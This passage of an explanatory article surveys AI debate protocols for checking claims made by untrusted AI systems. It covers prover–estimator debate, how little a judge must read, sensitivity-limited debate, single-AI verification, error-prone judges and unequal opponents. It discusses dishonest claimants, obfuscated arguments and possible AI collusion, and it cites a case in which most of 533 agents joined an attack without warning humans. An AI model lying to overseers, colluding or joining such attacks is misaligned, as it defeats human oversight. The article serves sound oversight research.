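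Suppose the main claim is true but the estimator gives it a probability of only 20 per cent. The prover says this is too low. If the estimator then gives the smaller claims probabilities that imply 90 per cent for the main claim, the prover gains 0.7 times the weight of that round. If the estimator underestimates the smaller claims as well, the prover picks the worst estimate and continues. Eventually either the estimator contradicts itself or a person exposes the error. Later rounds carry more weight, so the prover recovers what it lost earlier.

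Suppose the main claim is false and rests on the 1,000 steps. The estimator says that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This implies that the main claim is false, as the estimator first answered, and gives each step a 99.9 per cent probability of being true. The step the prover picks almost certainly turns out to be true, and the prover gains only a thousandth of the weight of that round, so the estimator wins without finding the error.

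### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem gives one guarantee for each side. Let d be the number of times the debaters break a claim down, and let ρ (rho) measure how sensitive each larger claim is to errors in the smaller ones. If the prover knows the right answer to every claim and the argument is stable enough, an honest prover can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does. Conversely, for any strategy the prover adopts, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward below

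(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η (eta) is a margin that the estimator can shrink by computing more. A prover that often lies therefore earns less than an honest one. This second guarantee holds even if the argument is unstable.

Stability limits how much small errors can matter. If each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the larger claim can change with probability at most ρε. Suppose 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works, and the question is whether most of them do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to change the answer. Even if the errors fell on different studies at random, each of the 66 would have to be wrong about a quarter of the time for the answer to change every time, so ρ is about 4.

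If only 50 of the 99 studies found that the drug works, one wrong study among those 50 would be enough to make the answer wrong. Each of the 50 could be right 98 per cent of the time and the answer could still be wrong every time, so ρ is 50. In the argument with 1,000 steps, where every step must be true, ρ is 1,000.

The protocol fails for true conclusions that rest on such fragile arguments. Against a sound argument of 1,000 steps, a dishonest estimator can say that exactly one step is false, just as the honest one did. The prover knows that every step is true but can again gain only a thousandth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this loss because they think it is safer to reject a true claim than to reward a false one. They suggest using a proof checker for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This division is sensible, but the protocol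 avoids the hardest obfuscated arguments by also rejecting honest arguments with the same structure.

The guarantees are also demanding in practice. For training, they mainly imply that a prover that has learned the best strategy will usually be right. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, guaranteeing more than 95 per cent right answers requires that the argument be stable on all but one question in 25,600, and that the prover be able to give all the right answers equally often. The estimator's computation can grow steeply with the number of smaller claims in each round. One factor in the proof's upper limit on that computation rises from 128 for two claims to about 10 billion for ten.

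An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the mistake, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, return to debaters with unlimited computing power and ask how many bits of the debate a judge must read. They prove that reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, is enough to settle any question that debate can settle efficiently. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits of the debate.

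The method resembles the one for written-out arguments. The claimant writes down the result of every elementary step in a calculation, and the challenger names one that is wrong. If there are s steps, the judge reads about log₂ s bits to identify that step, then three more to check it. For a million steps, the total is about 23 bits.

A question a million bits long needs at least about 20 queries, and the same method would need 43 if checking the debate took a trillion steps. The paper gives the lower figure for problems of any complexity. The number of queries still grows very slowly, and the result adds to the 2018 theorem, which limited the judge's work but did not show that the judge could skip nearly all of the debate.

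Most of those bits only identify which message an auditor should read. It takes 22 bits to name one of the 2.7 million messages from the Navier–Stokes work. A person could read that number in a second but might need an hour to understand the message. The paper leaves open whether the judge's share stays this small when the debaters have limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models behave this way.

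### A protocol that tests how fragile an argument is

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) study limited debaters in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In their protocol, the claimant breaks its claim into smaller ones and answers each. The challenger calculates how sensitive the larger claim is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ, the claimant loses at once. Otherwise, the challenger picks one of the smaller claims at random, with higher odds for those that matter more, and the debate continues with that claim. At the end, a person judges a single small claim.

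In the example of the 66 studies, the challenger picks one at random. If most studies do not support the drug, at least 17 answers are false, so the challenger has at least a one in four chance of picking a false one. After d rounds, the chance of catching a claimant whose first answer was wrong is at least 1/ρᵈ.

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, one debate would have a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer. Running the debate 191 times would raise that chance to 95 per cent, and a person would have to judge 191 small claims. If each claim broke into 99 others, the full argument would contain 99³, or 970,299, small claims.

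This protocol improves on the prover–estimator protocol in two ways. Its guarantee holds for each question, not just on average over many. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas the estimator in the earlier protocol has to adapt to the prover it faces. But this protocol applies to the same kinds of question and still rejects fragile arguments.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on the same question if it can only ask for human judgements and can't inspect how people reach them. With ρ = 4 at every split and three rounds, the challenger and judge together would have to consult at least 58 judgements, including those the challenger predicts without asking anybody, to be right 95 per cent of the time. The amount of checking depends on how sensitive the question is.

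### Checking without an opponent

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate assumes two equally able AI systems, one of which tells the truth. They prove that a single untrusted AI can convince a judge without a debate if the question is stable, meaning that a small share of wrong answers would not change the conclusion.

For example, a bank might ask whether at least 900 of its 1,000 loan refusals in one day followed its policy, and its agents might answer that 960 did. If the true number is below 900, at least 61 of those 960 answers are false. An officer who checks 46 of the 960 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. The agents must commit to their answers before they know which ones the officer will check. In one of their protocols, Chen and colleagues use a checksum for this, which is a short code calculated from all the answers.

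If the bank asks whether every refusal followed the policy, random checks no longer help much, because one exception among 1,000 would make the answer no. Earlier researchers had proved that no protocol with a single AI can check the answer to every such question with little effort. The method also requires someone to specify the whole calculation in advance, while a claimant can decide how to break down its claims during a debate.

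### Breaking a deliberation into claims

All these protocols assume that the debaters can break a claim into smaller ones and that everyone agrees on how to combine the answers. Questions about what a group of agents did often meet both conditions. One claim in the Hugging Face case is that most of the 533 agents already on the message board joined the attack. This can be split into 533 smaller claims, one for each agent. More than 90 per cent of the agents joined, so nearly half of the positive answers would have to be wrong for the overall claim to be false.

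A single warning in any of about 1,200 transcripts would disprove the claim that no agent warned a human, just as one wrong step invalidates a proof. A challenger that checked one transcript at random would probably miss the warning. Auditors will often care most about claims of this kind, for example that no agent stole a password or that no refusal depended on the applicant's gender.

Questions about reasons are harder to break down. The loan decision in the earlier example depended on whether commission counts as reliable income, and two loan officers could disagree about that even if they agreed on every fact about the applicant. A bank can write a rule that settles the question, but then the debate shows only whether the agents followed the rule. If the agents exchanged vectors, the debaters would have to agree on a translation before they had any statements to dispute.

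### Judges who make mistakes

Even the smallest claim in a debate can be difficult for a person to judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which one side says that the first mistake is in a particular lemma. The debaters narrow this down to one inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who does not know these terms may still see that the conclusion follows from the premises, but may also miss a hidden flaw. Carro and colleagues found that people in experiments judged even short debates with only moderate success.

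Small error rates matter because the protocols repeat so many debates. If a person wrongly rejects 1 per cent of true claims, an honest claimant in the protocol by Li and colleagues would lose at least one of 191 debates about 85 per cent of the time. The bank therefore could not treat a single loss as proof of a lie and would have to compare how often claimants lose. If the person also accepts 1 per cent of false claims, an honest claimant would lose 1 per cent of its debates and a lying one at least 2.5 per cent. Telling them apart reliably would take several hundred debates.

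That calculation assumes random errors. If people consistently misjudge a certain kind of claim, a claimant can build its argument out of such claims, and repetition will not correct the result. The doubly efficient protocol can handle raters who disagree, but not a mistake that most of them share. The paper that introduced it lists judges who are wrong on some questions as an open problem. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) begins to study judges who are occasionally wrong, and also proves that an adversarial debate is not always the best way to learn from a judge.

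### Finding an equally able opponent

A challenger much weaker than the claimant may be unable to refute the claimant's lies. Irving and colleagues propose using two copies of one model, which would have the same abilities. But a claimant that speaks for a group of agents may also be able to use the group's results and months of its computation. The Navier–Stokes group had about 10,000 agents, so one more copy of their model would not be an equal opponent. In the prover–estimator protocol, the estimator needs somewhat more computation than the prover, so the auditor might need at least as much computation as the group used.

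The challenger needs to know much less in the protocol by Li and colleagues. It only has to know how the claims combine, not which ones are false, and it then picks a claim at random. For a simple majority vote among claims, a bank could use ordinary software as the challenger, so it wouldn't need a second AI that is as capable as the first and might collude with it. Someone would still have to check that the smaller claims settle the larger one.

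The claimant has the harder task, because it must know the right answer at every level to be sure of defending a true conclusion. A group of agents may not have those answers. If its members voted for different reasons or copied a conclusion from one another, the decision can be right even though no agent can defend it step by step.
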